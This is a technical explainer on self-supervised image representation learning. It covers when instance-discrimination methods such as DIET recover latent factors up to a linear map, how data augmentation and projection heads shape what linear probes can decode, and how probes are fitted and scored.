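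Even the statistical kind may not hold when two models' predictions are only nearly equal. Roeder and colleagues' proof covers exact equality, which training never quite reaches. Nelson and colleagues describe a 2025 result by Nielsen and colleagues, who showed for language models that a small difference between two models' predicted probabilities, by the usual measure, does not guarantee similar representations.

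### Why the guarantee stops at a linear map

If we apply the same rotation to every latent vector and class vector, and adjust the generator so that each image stays the same, the inner products v_c·z, the labels and the loss don't change. We therefore can't tell from the training data which latents were the original ones. Stretching the latents and compensating in the class vectors also preserves the inner products, so an encoder and head without length constraints can learn the latents transformed by any invertible matrix A.

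The theorem's limit also has a more general explanation in nonlinear independent component analysis (ICA), the study of how to recover hidden signals from complicated mixtures of them. The closest method to DIET in that field predates it. In *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016) cut a recording of several signals into time segments and trained a network to tell which segment each moment came from. The segment numbers are as arbitrary as DIET's image numbers, and they too discarded the classifier after training.

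They assumed that the log-density of each hidden signal s depends on the segment only through a product λq(s), where λ varies between segments and the function q does not. This is called an exponential family of order one. The same kind of proof then shows that the network's output is a linear function of the values q(s). In many recordings, the strength of the fluctuations changes over time. For Gaussian signals, q(s) is then proportional to the square of s, so the network recovers the squared signals, up to a linear map, rather than the signals themselves.

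In the DIET theorem, therefore, whatever function of the factors enters the log-odds between labels becomes linearly decodable. Reizinger and colleagues assumed a von Mises-Fisher distribution, which has κv_c in the role of λ and z itself in the role of q(z), so the factors themselves become linearly decodable. If they had instead assumed that classes differ in how much an object's position varies but not in its average position, the same proof would have shown that the square of the position is linearly decodable, and a probe for the position itself might fail.

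Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, worked out when labels are informative enough to recover each factor separately, up to a distortion of that factor's scale. Roughly, the slope and the curvature of each factor's log-density must vary independently as the label changes. In an exponential family of order one, a new label multiplies both by the same amount, so the curvature adds no information. Hyvärinen and colleagues proved that the condition can never hold for such families. For the von Mises-Fisher distribution, the curvature is zero. Extending the DIET theorem to separated factors would therefore take different assumptions or an additional processing step.

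### Supervised classifiers and contrastive pairs

The proof doesn't require each label to belong to a single image, so class labels can replace the image numbers. The same equation then holds with one weight vector per class, and the representation is again linear in z. This is Reizinger and colleagues' second theorem, which makes ordinary supervised classification a special case of instance discrimination. They conclude that almost any classification task can produce a linear representation, as long as its labels fit the assumed process.

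The supervised theorem also assumes that all classes are equally common, which Reizinger and colleagues acknowledge is often false. If leopards are three times as common as jaguars, the equation gains a constant, log 3. The head in their setup has no offsets, but adding one per class would absorb the constant, so the theorem probably doesn't need this assumption. Hyvärinen and Morioka's classifier has such offsets, and their version of the equation includes this term.

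A similar theory applies to contrastive methods such as SimCLR. *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) analyzes the InfoNCE family of losses, which includes SimCLR's. It assumes that latents are uniformly distributed on a sphere and that the latents of an image's second view follow a von Mises-Fisher distribution centered on those of the first. Under these assumptions, and with unlimited negative examples, the encoder that minimizes the loss preserves the inner product between any two latent vectors, up to a common scale. Apart from that scale, the encoder can only rotate or reflect the sphere, so it recovers the factors up to an orthogonal matrix.

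The DIET theorem improves on the InfoNCE theory in two ways. Its class vectors allow for separate clusters, such as leopards and bookcases, which an even spread over the sphere rules out. It also describes the layer that practitioners keep, while the InfoNCE theory describes the network's final output, which they usually discard along with the projection head.

More recent work extends linear recovery to methods that do not use cross-entropy classification. *DSReg* (2026) describes a result by Klindt and colleagues about LeJEPA, a method that trains an encoder to predict the representation of one observation from that of a related one. If the latent factors are normally distributed and the representation is constrained to be as well, the best encoder recovers the factors up to a rotation.

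### Tests on synthetic data

To test the theorem where the true factors are known, Reizinger and colleagues drew latent vectors from the process the theorem assumes and passed them through a random but invertible neural network, which served as the generator. They trained another network as the encoder. Then they fitted a linear map from the encoder's representation to the true latents and measured, on held-out data, the share of the latents' variance that the map predicts (R-squared).

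With 1,000 samples, 100 classes, five latent dimensions and κ = 10, DIET scored about 99 percent. When the weight vectors had length 1, the fitted map was almost exactly a rotation. Training on class labels instead of image numbers scored slightly higher in nearly every setting. The table shows how changing one condition at a time affected the supervised score.

| Condition | R-squared with class labels |
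|---|---|
| standard setting | 99.8% |
| 10 latent dimensions | 97.2% |
| 20 latent dimensions | 82.1% |
| 10 classes | 97.5% |
| concentration κ = 50 | 65.5% |
| normal distribution around class vectors | 99.6% |
| Laplace distribution around class vectors | 85.4% |

The fall at κ = 50 is the most striking because that setting meets every assumption of the theorem. Zimmermann and colleagues used a similar generator with ten latent dimensions and found that a linear fit to the raw observations, without an encoder, scored about 67 percent. So in the tight-cluster test, training an encoder may have improved little on using none.

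The equation from the proof helps explain why. If 100 class vectors point in random directions in five dimensions, a typical one is about 26 degrees from its nearest neighbour. For a latent vector at the centre of its class, the odds in favour of that class over the neighbour are less than 3 to 1 when κ is 10, and well over 100 to 1 when κ is 50. At 50, almost every answer is nearly certain, so fairly crude features bring the loss close to its minimum. All the model has left to learn is the exact size of very small probabilities, which barely affects the loss.

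Reizinger and colleagues call this loss saturation. Once the loss is nearly flat, random variation between batches outweighs the gradient, and training stalls before it reaches the linear solution. Larger batches raised the scores for tight clusters, which supports this explanation. The theorem describes the exact optimum, so these results do not contradict it, but they show that an encoder can get very close to the lowest loss and still be far from linear.

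They give the same explanation for the decline in DIET's score as the number of latent dimensions grows. The score had already fallen to about 93 percent with ten dimensions. Using more classes raised the score. With only 10 classes, it was extremely low in both 10 and 20 dimensions, as expected, because the theorem requires at least 11 classes for 10 dimensions and 21 for 20. The decline in higher dimensions is a concern for real images, since photographs probably vary in far more than 20 ways.

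The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal distribution. Reizinger and colleagues traced the lower score to the tails, and the score rose as they cut off more of them. Another possible reason, based on the proof, is that the log-odds between two Laplace distributions depend on absolute values. These change slope where a latent factor equals a class vector's coordinate, so no linear encoder can match the log-odds exactly.

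The normal distribution also counts as a violation of the assumptions, but it hardly tests them. For two normal distributions with the same spread, centred on points of the unit sphere, the log-odds are exactly (v_i − v_k)·z divided by the variance. This is the same linear form as before, so the proof needs almost no change. A score of 99.6 percent is therefore expected, and it is little evidence of how well the theorem's conclusion holds when the assumptions fail badly.

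Linear decoding was more robust for the weight vectors than for the representations, as Juhos and colleagues had already found. With Laplace latents, a linear map from DIET's weight vectors still predicted the class vectors with an R-squared above 99 percent, while a linear map from the representations predicted the latents with an R-squared of about 85 percent. One likely reason is that many samples shape each weight vector, so their irregularities average out, whereas each representation depends on a single image.

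DIET also tolerated wrong labels. When Reizinger and colleagues replaced 80 percent of the image numbers with random ones, the score for the latents fell only slightly. Averaged over the random replacements, the loss equals the loss with label smoothing of 0.8, the value Balestriero chose for training DIET. The theorem does not cover smoothing, so this experiment is the best evidence that smoothing does little harm to linear recovery.

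Random errors spread evenly over all labels add the same small probability to each one. This preserves the ranking of the labels but pulls the ratios between their probabilities closer to 1, and the linear equation depends on those ratios. Reizinger and colleagues are therefore not quite right to attribute the tolerance to symmetry and argue that such errors should not change the best logits. The experiment shows more robustness than their proof explains.

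### How the assumptions fit real training

In *Position*, Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025) argue that theory of this kind cannot yet explain why self-supervised learning works so well in practice. They call latent spheres and von Mises-Fisher distributions "neither principled nor realistic", and list effects the theory leaves out, including limited data, training time and the choice of network. All four authors had also worked on the DIET theorem.

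Limited data weakens the step in the proof where the softmax equals the true probabilities. On a fixed set of training images, a large network can lower its loss further by pushing the probability of each correct answer toward 1. Researchers call the extreme form of this neural collapse. If the head gives the leopard a probability of 1, the ratio between the probabilities of the jaguar and the bookcase is no longer usable, and the linear equation depends on that ratio. Augmentation and label smoothing both limit this effect, but the theorem does not establish how much of either is enough.

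Theorems about finite datasets are rare, and in their position paper Reizinger and colleagues name only two exceptions to the assumption of unlimited data. One of them, *On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022), examines how varied a limited sample has to be, but for ICA in which a network learns to tell true pairs of data and label from shuffled ones. No comparable result exists for DIET, so nobody can calculate how many photographs would bring an encoder within, say, 5 percent of a linear map.

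Assuming that the latents lie on a sphere causes a different kind of problem. An object's orientation is a natural latent factor, but the set of all rotations in three dimensions has a different shape from a sphere. A full turn also brings an object back to its starting orientation. An encoder can represent the angle by its sine and cosine, and a linear probe can read those, but no weighted sum of them equals the angle itself over the full turn. Reizinger and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

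They reply that linear recovery still seems to work when some assumptions fail, citing the synthetic tests and linear probes on rendered images and ImageNet-X. The synthetic tests support this less than they appear to. They varied the distribution of latents around the class vectors, the placement of those vectors and the accuracy of the labels. But none used latents shaped like rotations, and all drew the augmented views from the same distribution as the rest of the class, as the theorem assumes.

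That last assumption fails for real photographs, because crops of one photograph share its background and lighting. Under the assumption, two augmented views of one leopard photograph would be no more alike than views of two different leopard photographs, since every view would depend only on the class, and no encoder could tell photographs of the same class apart. An encoder can tell real photographs apart, so training need not give two leopard photographs the same weight vector. Reizinger and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may not be realistic and leave relaxing it to future work.

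The theorem can still apply here if we treat each photograph as its own class. Each photograph then has its own point on the sphere, and the von Mises-Fisher distribution describes only the effect of augmentation. The theorem's assumptions allow this, and the proof does not change. In the synthetic tests, DIET still scored above 98 percent when there were as many classes as samples.

But this requires augmentation to shift every latent factor, and by similar amounts. A colour shift changes hue but not position, and no standard augmentation turns a leopard around to show its other side. If augmentation never alters some factor, two photographs that differ in it never produce the same view. The true odds between their labels are then infinite, so the linear equation cannot hold for any finite representation, and the theorem does not cover that factor. In the position paper, Reizinger and colleagues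 likewise conclude that augmentations would have to cover every way the data can vary, which they call rather unrealistic. They add that the distribution also cannot describe heavy crops, which are crucial to self-supervised training.

Researchers cannot check this requirement directly for photographs, because doing so would require knowing the true latent factors. Nelson and colleagues make this point about the InfoNCE theory, which also assumes that augmentation acts equally in all directions.

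*InfoNCE* (2024), a paper named after the loss, relaxes the requirements on contrastive pairs by letting augmentation change some factors more than others. It adjusts the loss to learn a separate weight for each factor. Under its assumptions, the best encoder mixes only factors that augmentation changes equally strongly, so unequal augmentation leaves less mixing than equal augmentation. Every factor still has to vary at least a little between the two views.

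## What data augmentation removes and what survives

Real augmentation changes some latent factors a great deal and others not at all, which violates a requirement of the DIET theorem and affects what a linear probe can decode afterwards. An encoder trained with strong colour shifts may separate bookcases from wardrobes very well but retain little information that a probe can use to tell a brown bookcase from a white one.

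### Why a shared label favours ignoring colour

All augmented views of an image have the same target. Suppose two photographs differ only in hue, 0.2 in one and 0.4 in the other, and augmentation shifts hue by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ. For a view with hue 0.2, the log-odds that it came from the first photograph are 0.2²/(2σ²). If σ is 0.05, the log-odds are 8, or odds of about 3,000 to 1, so the encoder can lower the loss a lot by recording hue. If σ is 0.5, the odds are only 1.08 to 1, so dropping hue barely raises the loss.

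Random crops have the same effect on position and size. Each crop takes a different part of the photograph at a different scale, so an object's position and size in the frame become poor clues to which photograph the crop came from.

Keeping a useless clue also raises the loss. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the logits, so random fluctuations in the logits raise the average loss above its value at the mean logits. If the correct image has probability P and its logit fluctuates with a small variance v, the extra loss is about vP(1 − P)/2. To avoid this extra loss, the encoder and head have to produce logits that don't change with hue.

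The representation itself can still change. If all the weight vectors have the same component along some direction, moving f(x) in that direction adds the same amount to every logit, and the softmax cancels it. An encoder could store hue there without affecting the softmax output. With tens of thousands of weight vectors, a direction where the components match exactly is unlikely, but there may be directions in which they barely differ.

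### The content-and-style theorem

Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, worked out what an ideal encoder keeps. They divide the latent factors into content c, which augmentation never changes, and style s, which it may change. In their model, the same generator produces the original image and the augmented view, with the same c and a new s. An augmentation need not change every style factor. For example, a colour shift doesn't change position.

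The theorem assumes that the generator is smooth and invertible, with a smooth inverse, and that the factors vary continuously and can take any combination of values. Each style factor must have some chance of changing, and when it changes, it must be able to take any value near its old one. Unlike most earlier theory, the theorem allows factors to depend on one another, including cases where content causes style.

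The encoder outputs as many numbers as there are content factors, each between 0 and 1, and training minimises

E‖f(x) − f(x′)‖² − H(f(x)),

where x and x′ are two views of the same image and H is entropy, which is highest when the representations spread evenly over the available space. Any dependence on style makes some pairs of views differ and so raises the first term. The entropy term protects the content, because an encoder that dropped a content factor could not fill all the available dimensions.

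At the minimum of the training loss, f(x) = h(c) for some invertible function h. The representation then contains all the information about content, and no information about style beyond what content predicts. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can decode the content, because h may be nonlinear.

SimCLR's loss approaches this objective as the number of comparison images grows. The theorem doesn't cover DIET, although DIET's loss also rewards agreement between views and separation between images. In *Improving Self-Supervised Learning by Characterizing Idealized Representations*, Dubois, Hashimoto and colleagues found conditions under which linear probes reach perfect accuracy, but only for tasks whose answers stay the same under augmentation. The guarantee doesn't cover naming an object's colour if training used colour shifts.

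To test their theorem, von Kügelgen and colleagues generated data from five content and five style factors and trained an encoder on it with a contrastive loss. They then used nonlinear regression to predict the factors from the encoder's output and scored the predictions by R-squared.

| How the factors varied | Content | Style |
|---|---|---|
| all style factors change in every pair | 1.00 | 0.07 |
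| each style factor changes with probability 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| as above, with correlations within content and within style | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| as above, with content also influencing style | 0.99 | 0.80 |

The 0.80 is consistent with the theorem, because style in that test was partly a linear function of content. The 0.37 arose because correlated content factors need fewer dimensions, and the encoder used the spare dimensions for style, which raises the entropy of its output. The same thing happened whenever the encoder had more outputs than there were content factors. Encoders for photographs have hundreds or thousands of outputs, so they may have many dimensions to spare.

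Content was also easier to read than the theorem promises. In the hardest setting, a linear regression recovered it with an R-squared of 0.98.

### Augmentation on rendered objects

In a more realistic test, von Kügelgen and colleagues rendered images of seven kinds of object, including a teapot, a hare and a dragon, with known positions, rotations, lighting and hues. They trained a ResNet-18 with SimCLR's loss and ordinary augmentations, then tried to predict each factor from the network's eight outputs. The class column below shows a linear classifier's accuracy, and the other columns show the R-squared of a nonlinear regression.

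| Augmentation | Class | Object position | Object hue | Background hue | Object rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| colour shifts | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| large crops and colour shifts | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| small crops and colour shifts | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

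Colour shifts removed almost all information about background hue, as expected. With small crops alone, the classifier did no better than guessing among seven classes, even though cropping does not change an object's class and class should therefore count as content. The encoder probably learned little besides background hue, because hue was enough to match two crops of the same image. Adding colour shifts made hue useless for matching, and class accuracy rose to 100 percent.

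So an encoder can leave out a factor that augmentation never changes, if an easier one already solves the task. The theorem rules this out only for an encoder at the exact optimum with unlimited data. Von Kügelgen and colleagues add that colour distortion produces colour combinations that their renderer never does, and that an encoder may use these extra variations instead of class.

Other factors survived augmentations that should have removed them. Cropping changes an object's position in the frame, but position still had a score of 0.59 or 0.69 when crops and colour shifts were combined. Part of that score comes from the dataset, in which an object's position and rotation depend on its class. The score of about 0.30 for object hue probably has the same source, since changing the hues directly in the renderer, rather than distorting the image, also gave 0.30.

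They repeated the experiment on photographs of objects moved by a robotic arm and saw a similar trend, with some caveats.

### Why removal is often incomplete

The formula for the extra loss, vP(1 − P)/2, may partly explain why unwanted information survives. When the correct image has a probability of 0.5, P(1 − P) is 0.25. At 0.99 it is about 0.01, so the same fluctuation in the logit adds about 25 times less loss. Once the network assigns a high probability to the correct image for most training examples, removing the remaining traces of colour reduces the loss very little.

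The encoder also gets little gradient to learn more. Without label smoothing, the gradient on the correct logit is proportional to 1 − P, which is only 0.01 at that point. The same loss saturation kept encoders far from the linear solution in the tests with tight clusters. An encoder can therefore stop improving while some factors are only partly learned and others only partly removed.

DIET's heavy label smoothing should reduce the first problem. With a smoothing value of 0.8, the best probability for the correct image is about 0.2, where P(1 − P) is still 0.16, so the loss keeps penalising fluctuations until the end of training. This follows from the formula, but showing how much it matters for colour or position would take an experiment with different smoothing values.

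A second reason is that augmentation only approximates natural variation. Zhang, Ghaemi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Supervised Learning from Structural Invariance* that changing the brightness of every pixel does not reproduce how lighting differs between objects, or between indoors and outdoors. An encoder can become insensitive to a picture's overall brightness and still encode which side of a face is in shadow.

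### What the projection head absorbs

The layer before the projection head, which researchers usually probe, keeps more information about what augmentation changes than the head's output does. The next table shows how well linear regressions predicted the factors of the rendered objects before and after the last layer, in the experiment with small crops and colour shifts.

| Factor | Before | After |
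|---|---|---|
| object position (three axes) | 0.68 to 0.76 | 0.19 to 0.50 |
| object rotation (three axes) | 0.49 to 0.50 | 0.29 to 0.30 |
| spotlight position | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| background hue | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| spotlight hue | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Background hue looks completely lost at the output but is partly readable one layer earlier. The comparison is slightly uneven because a regression can use 100 numbers from the earlier layer but only eight from the output. Spotlight hue was unreadable in both places, so using an earlier layer does not always help.

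The last layer can also lose content that the augmentation leaves unchanged. When von Kügelgen and colleagues changed only the hues in the renderer during training, a nonlinear regression for one of the object's three position coordinates scored 0.88 one layer before the output and 0.15 at the output. They call the loss inexplicable.

Bordes, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) studied this effect at ImageNet scale in *Guillotine Regularization*. They attached a three-layer head to a ResNet-50, trained the network with several methods and fitted linear probes at each layer. For self-supervised methods, accuracy on the ImageNet classes was up to about 30 percentage points higher just before the head than at its end. For ordinary supervised training, the two accuracies hardly differed.

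They argue that the last layers specialise in the training task, and that the head keeps the rest of the network from doing so. Most layers also discard some information about the image. When they replaced SimCLR's usual head with purely linear layers, accuracy at the end of the head dropped sharply only if a narrow middle layer forced the head to discard information.

Several of their experiments changed how closely the training task matched the later one:

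- They trained networks to predict the rotation of a rendered object. Linear probes read rotation best at the last layer, but they read the angle of the spotlight best three to five layers earlier.
- They trained a supervised network on 250 ImageNet classes. For those classes, the accuracy of probes at the two ends of the head differed by about 3 points. For other sets of 250 classes, the probe at the end of the head was up to 10 points worse.
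- They trained SimCLR on pairs of different photographs from the same class, so that its task matched the probe's. With a well-chosen temperature, the gap almost disappeared. With a bad one, accuracy at the end of the head could drop by 20 points, while accuracy before the head hardly changed.

In a network trained with Barlow Twins, another self-supervised method, the layers had similar accuracy at first, and the gap appeared only after about 10 epochs. This would be expected if the head gradually specialises, but it doesn't show which information the last layers lose.

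Keeping part of the head sometimes works better than removing all of it. Bordes and colleagues tested a supervised network on ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs with added blur, noise, fog and similar damage. The probe's error was lowest after the head's first layer, at 58.0, compared with 63.3 before the head, 58.8 after the second layer and 59.0 after the third. However, an earlier version of the paper reported that accuracy on foggy images was almost 7 points lower at the end of the head than before it. The evidence on damaged images is therefore mixed, and finding the best layer requires trying several.

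DIET has no projection head to discard information about colour and position after the encoder, so its representation might lose more of this information than the layer researchers usually probe in SimCLR.

### How augmentation affects DIET

*Occam's Razor for Self Supervised Learning* varied the strength of DIET's augmentation on TinyImageNet, a low-resolution dataset with 200 of ImageNet's classes. The weakest setting used random crops and horizontal flips. The middle one added colour shifts and random conversion to greyscale, and the strongest also blurred images and erased random patches. The table gives the accuracy of a linear probe trained to predict the classes.

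| Network | Crops and flips | Plus colour changes | Plus blur and erasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 31.5% | 43.6% | 43.9% |
| ResNet-34 | 32.9% | 45.6% | 45.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 40.2% | 48.8% | 50.8% |
| ResNet-101 | 40.1% | 49.7% | 50.8% |

The colour changes raised ResNet-34's accuracy by almost 13 points. Without them, an encoder can recognise many training photographs by their overall colours, much as SimCLR's encoder matched rendered objects by the background. The blur and erasing added only 0.15 points, about as much as accuracy varied between the five training runs.

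This experiment measures only class accuracy. Making colour less useful improved the features that help identify objects, but it could also have made a probe for colour less accurate. The best augmentation for identifying classes may not be the best for every other concept.

Stronger augmentation helps only up to a point. In *Beyond Instance Consistency*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained the contrastive method MoCo-v2 on 100 ImageNet classes with different kinds of crops, then fitted a linear probe to classify 37 breeds of cat and dog. With standard crops, the probe reached 43.9 percent accuracy. Larger crops, which make the two views of an image more alike, lowered this to 36.3 percent, and smaller crops raised it to 45.9 percent. But when the smaller crops were also prevented from overlapping, accuracy fell to 40.4 percent, presumably because the two views often had too little in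 common.

### Embedding rank

Researchers can use the rank of a representation's embeddings to estimate how much of the available space it uses, without choosing any concepts. Gan and colleagues found that DIET's embeddings have a higher rank than those of SimCLR or VICReg on TinyImageNet and on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They take this as a sign that DIET captures more latent information.

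To compute a rank, one stacks the vectors for many images into a matrix, with one row per image, and finds its singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on. These measure how far the vectors extend in each of a set of perpendicular directions. The ordinary rank counts the singular values above zero, but in a trained network nearly all of them are slightly above zero. *RankMe* (2022) therefore uses a smoother count:

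p_k = σ_k / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …), effective rank = exp(−Σ p_k log p_k).

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. If the values are 17, 1, 1 and 1, the effective rank is 1.8, because nearly all the variation lies along one direction.

*RankMe* tested the measure on 110 models and found that it could separate successful training from poor training without labels. For three methods, choosing settings with it produced models at most 1.4 points less accurate on ImageNet than the best models found using labels.

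Low rank can be a sign that augmentation has removed too much. Meta AI's *Understanding dimensional collapse* describes how overly strong augmentation can make contrastive training flatten some directions of the representation. It also describes how this can happen without strong augmentation, because gradient descent aligns neighbouring layers and the smaller singular values grow far more slowly than the large ones. Low rank alone is therefore not enough to show that augmentation was responsible.

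A high effective rank is even weaker evidence that a representation encodes named concepts. An encoder that assigned each image independent random numbers would have close to the highest possible effective rank, but a probe could not decode any concept from it on new images. The probe might do well on the images used to fit it, since extra dimensions make it easier to separate any set of points, even with meaningless labels. Conversely, a concept such as hue may take up a single direction, and losing it would reduce the rank by at most about one, too little to notice when comparing representations with hundreds of dimensions.

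Effective rank can also change without any change in how well concepts can be decoded. If we multiply one coordinate of f(x) by 100, that coordinate dominates the singular values and the effective rank falls, but every concept stays as linearly decodable as before. DIET's training task also rewards any detail that distinguishes one training photograph from the rest, so some of the extra dimensions may hold details that are useful only for telling those photographs apart. Gan and colleagues' result is consistent with DIET keeping more colour or position information, but only probes for those concepts could confirm this.

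### Training that keeps what changes

Von Kügelgen and colleagues stress that the choice of augmentation determines what counts as content, and advise particular care in fields such as medical imaging. A colour shift that helps an encoder recognise leopards could make it ignore a change in tissue colour. The simplest remedy is to leave out the augmentation that changes the property of interest, but the tests with crops alone show how much this can worsen the representation.

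Zhang and colleagues try to avoid the trade-off. They work mainly with natural pairs, such as neighbouring video frames, whose differences are often worth keeping. A car in one frame may turn left or right in the next. If a standard method can't predict which, it can lower its loss by leaving the direction of the turn out of the representation.

AdaSSL adds a variable r that describes the difference between the two views. During training, a small network infers r from both views, and another uses r to adjust the first view's representation before the loss compares the two representations. Suppose an object's hue is 0.2 in one view and 0.4 in the other. The loss would normally penalise an encoder that records hue for this mismatch. If r contains the difference of 0.2, the adjustment removes the mismatch, and the encoder can keep the hue of both views.

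Left unchecked, r could simply contain the whole representation of the second view, and the encoder would have nothing to learn. The full loss therefore includes a penalty on r:

L = L_SSL((x, r), x′) + β L_reg(r),

where L_SSL is an ordinary self-supervised loss and β sets the strength of the penalty. One version of AdaSSL limits how much information r carries beyond what the first view already predicts. The other encourages r to be sparse, so that it describes each difference with only a few nonzero numbers.

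In experiments, AdaSSL recovered fine-grained image features better than the standard methods did. On videos, it captured random accelerations of objects that the other methods discarded, and it classified the objects no less accurately. DIET can't use AdaSSL in its current form because DIET processes one view at a time, so it has no second view from which to infer the difference between views.

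## Fitting a linear probe and scoring it on ImageNet classes

Most of the scores given so far come from probes. A probe's score depends on both the encoder and how the researcher fits and tests the probe. Those fitting and testing choices can shift the score by several percentage points.

### Fitting the probe

The standard procedure goes like this:

1. Freeze the encoder and run every labelled image through it.
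2. Take the output of one layer. If the layer gives several vectors per image, pool them into one.
3. Standardise each coordinate, by subtracting its mean over the training images and dividing by its standard deviation.
4. Fit a regularised logistic regression to the training images.
5. Try several strengths of regularisation and keep the one that does best on images set aside for tuning.
6. Score that probe on test images that played no part in the earlier steps.

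In step 4, the probe has a weight vector w_c and an offset b_c for each class c. The researcher looks for the weights and offsets that minimise

J = −(1/n) Σ_i log [ exp(w_{y_i}·u_i + b_{y_i}) / Σ_c exp(w_c·u_i + b_c) ] + λ Σ_c ‖w_c‖²,

where n is the number of training images, u_i is the standardised representation of image i and y_i is its label. The first term is the cross-entropy loss from DIET, with named classes in place of image numbers. Because the encoder is frozen, the u_i never change, which makes J convex. It has no false minima to get stuck in, so in principle everyone who uses the same data and the same λ ends up with the same probe.

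The second term penalises large weights, which discourages the probe from relying on tiny differences between images. It also makes the probe sensitive to scale, whereas stretching a representation makes no difference to an unpenalised linear probe. If an encoder stores hue in a coordinate 100 times smaller than the rest, the probe needs a weight 100 times larger to use it, and the penalty on that weight is 10,000 times larger. Standardising each coordinate fixes this, but it doesn't help if hue is stored as a small difference between two large coordinates that otherwise rise and fall together.

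In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026), the researchers averaged an encoder's 256 patch vectors for each ImageNet image and fitted a regularised linear classifier to the averages from 50 training images per class. They used a tenth of those images to choose among three values of the regularisation strength λ, then refitted the classifier on all 50,000 and scored it on the separate validation images.

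The patch vectors come from a Vision Transformer, a network that cuts an image into small squares and computes a vector for each. Most such networks also compute a "class token", an extra vector that summarises the whole image. Researchers may probe the class token, the average of the patch vectors or both. *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder* (2026) reports results for the class token alone and for the class token joined to the patch average, which gives the probe twice as many inputs.

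A linear probe's accuracy also depends on which layer it reads. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) compares probes at three places in the last block of a Vision Transformer with 307 million parameters. Averaged over 18 datasets, accuracy was 64.3 percent just before the block's nonlinear function, 68.2 percent just after it, and 66.0 percent at the block's final output. On photographs of food, accuracy rose from 72.8 percent before the function to 80.5 percent after it. The function acts on each number separately, so it adds no information and no extra coordinates. Like the product f₁f₂ in the example with coloured shapes, it makes existing information easier for a linear probe to use.

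### Top-1 accuracy, balanced accuracy and R-squared

With many classes, the usual metric is top-1 accuracy, the share of test images for which the probe gives the labelled class its highest score. Random guessing would get 0.1 percent on ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

Plain accuracy is misleading for a rare concept. If 1 percent of images have the concept, a probe that always predicts "no" is right 99 percent of the time. Balanced accuracy averages the share of positives and the share of negatives that the probe gets right, so this probe scores 50 percent, the same as guessing. Researchers often get the same effect by resampling the test set so that half of it is positive.

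A probe with high balanced accuracy can still produce mostly false positives in an ordinary collection, where few images have the concept. If 500 of 50,000 images have it and the probe classifies 90 percent of both positives and negatives correctly, it flags 450 of the positives but also 4,950 of the 49,500 negatives. Only about 8 percent of the flagged images have the concept.

For quantities such as position, the score is R-squared:

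R² = 1 − Σ(y_i − ŷ_i)² / Σ(y_i − ȳ)²,

where y_i is the true value, ŷ_i the probe's estimate and ȳ the mean of the true values. Always predicting the mean gives 0, and perfect prediction gives 1. If positions have a standard deviation of 10 centimetres and the probe's typical error is 5, R² is 0.75. On test images the score can be negative, when the probe does worse than the mean would.

None of these scores has a natural pass mark. Lee and colleagues define a feature as linearly represented if some linear map predicts it with an expected loss of at most ε, and ask researchers to state ε. A good test score is evidence that such a map exists, but a poor score may only mean that the researcher had too few images to find it.

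### Why training accuracy means little

For their tests on ImageNet-X, Reizinger and colleagues split the labelled photographs 70/30 into training and test sets, then resampled both so that positives and negatives were equally common. If a concept applies to 1 percent of 50,000 photographs, about 350 of the 500 positives go into the training set and 150 into the test set. With one negative for each positive, the probe trains on 700 images and is tested on 300. Repeating positives would make the sets larger but add no new examples of the concept.

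Suppose we require a probe on a ResNet-50's 2,048 coordinates to output exactly +1 for every positive training image and −1 for every negative. With 700 training images, this gives 700 equations in 2,049 unknowns, the weights and the offset. Unless some of the 700 vectors are redundant, the equations have a solution for any labels. An unpenalised probe could therefore reach 100 percent training accuracy on labels chosen by tossing a coin, but it would score only 50 percent on the test images. By a theorem Thomas Cover proved in 1965, a linear probe can separate half of all possible labellings even with 4,098 images, twice the number of unknowns.

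Real experiments show the same gap between training and test scores. *Occam's Razor for Self Supervised Learning* reports both for probes on BloodMNIST, a set of small images of blood cells. Training accuracy was similar for DIET and three other self-supervised methods, between 86 and 89 percent, but test accuracy was 89 percent for DIET, 54 for MoCo-v2, 47 for VICReg and 15 for SimCLR. Overfitting by the probe can't be the whole explanation, because there were 17,092 training images and only 512 coordinates. The encoders must have treated new images differently from the training images.

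A small test set also gives an imprecise estimate of accuracy. If a probe's true accuracy is p, its score on n independent images has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.8 and n = 300, this is 2.3 percentage points, so a 95 percent interval extends about 4.5 points either way. Two encoders that score 78 and 82 percent on such a test set may be equally good.

For a probe that performs at chance, the interval runs from about 44 to 56 percent. ImageNet-X has sixteen properties, and if sixteen probes all performed at chance, the probability that at least one would score above that range is about one in three. Reizinger and colleagues averaged their results over ten random seeds, which reduces the effect of any particular split. But all the splits draw on the same 500 positives, so the average is less precise than one from ten independent tests.

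### Baselines and control tasks

Even an accurate test score doesn't show how much the encoder's training contributed. For that, researchers need something to compare it with.

The pixel baseline applies the same kind of probe to the raw image. A photograph's 150,528 pixel values would give the probe far more freedom to overfit than a ResNet-50's 2,048 outputs, so Reizinger and colleagues reduced the pixels to 2,048 numbers, each a random weighted sum of all the pixel values. The weights are not learned, and a linear probe on these sums is still a linear function of the pixels. If the baseline probe can already tell dark photographs from light ones, a good score for "dark" on the encoder's output does not alone show that the encoder made the concept easier to decode.

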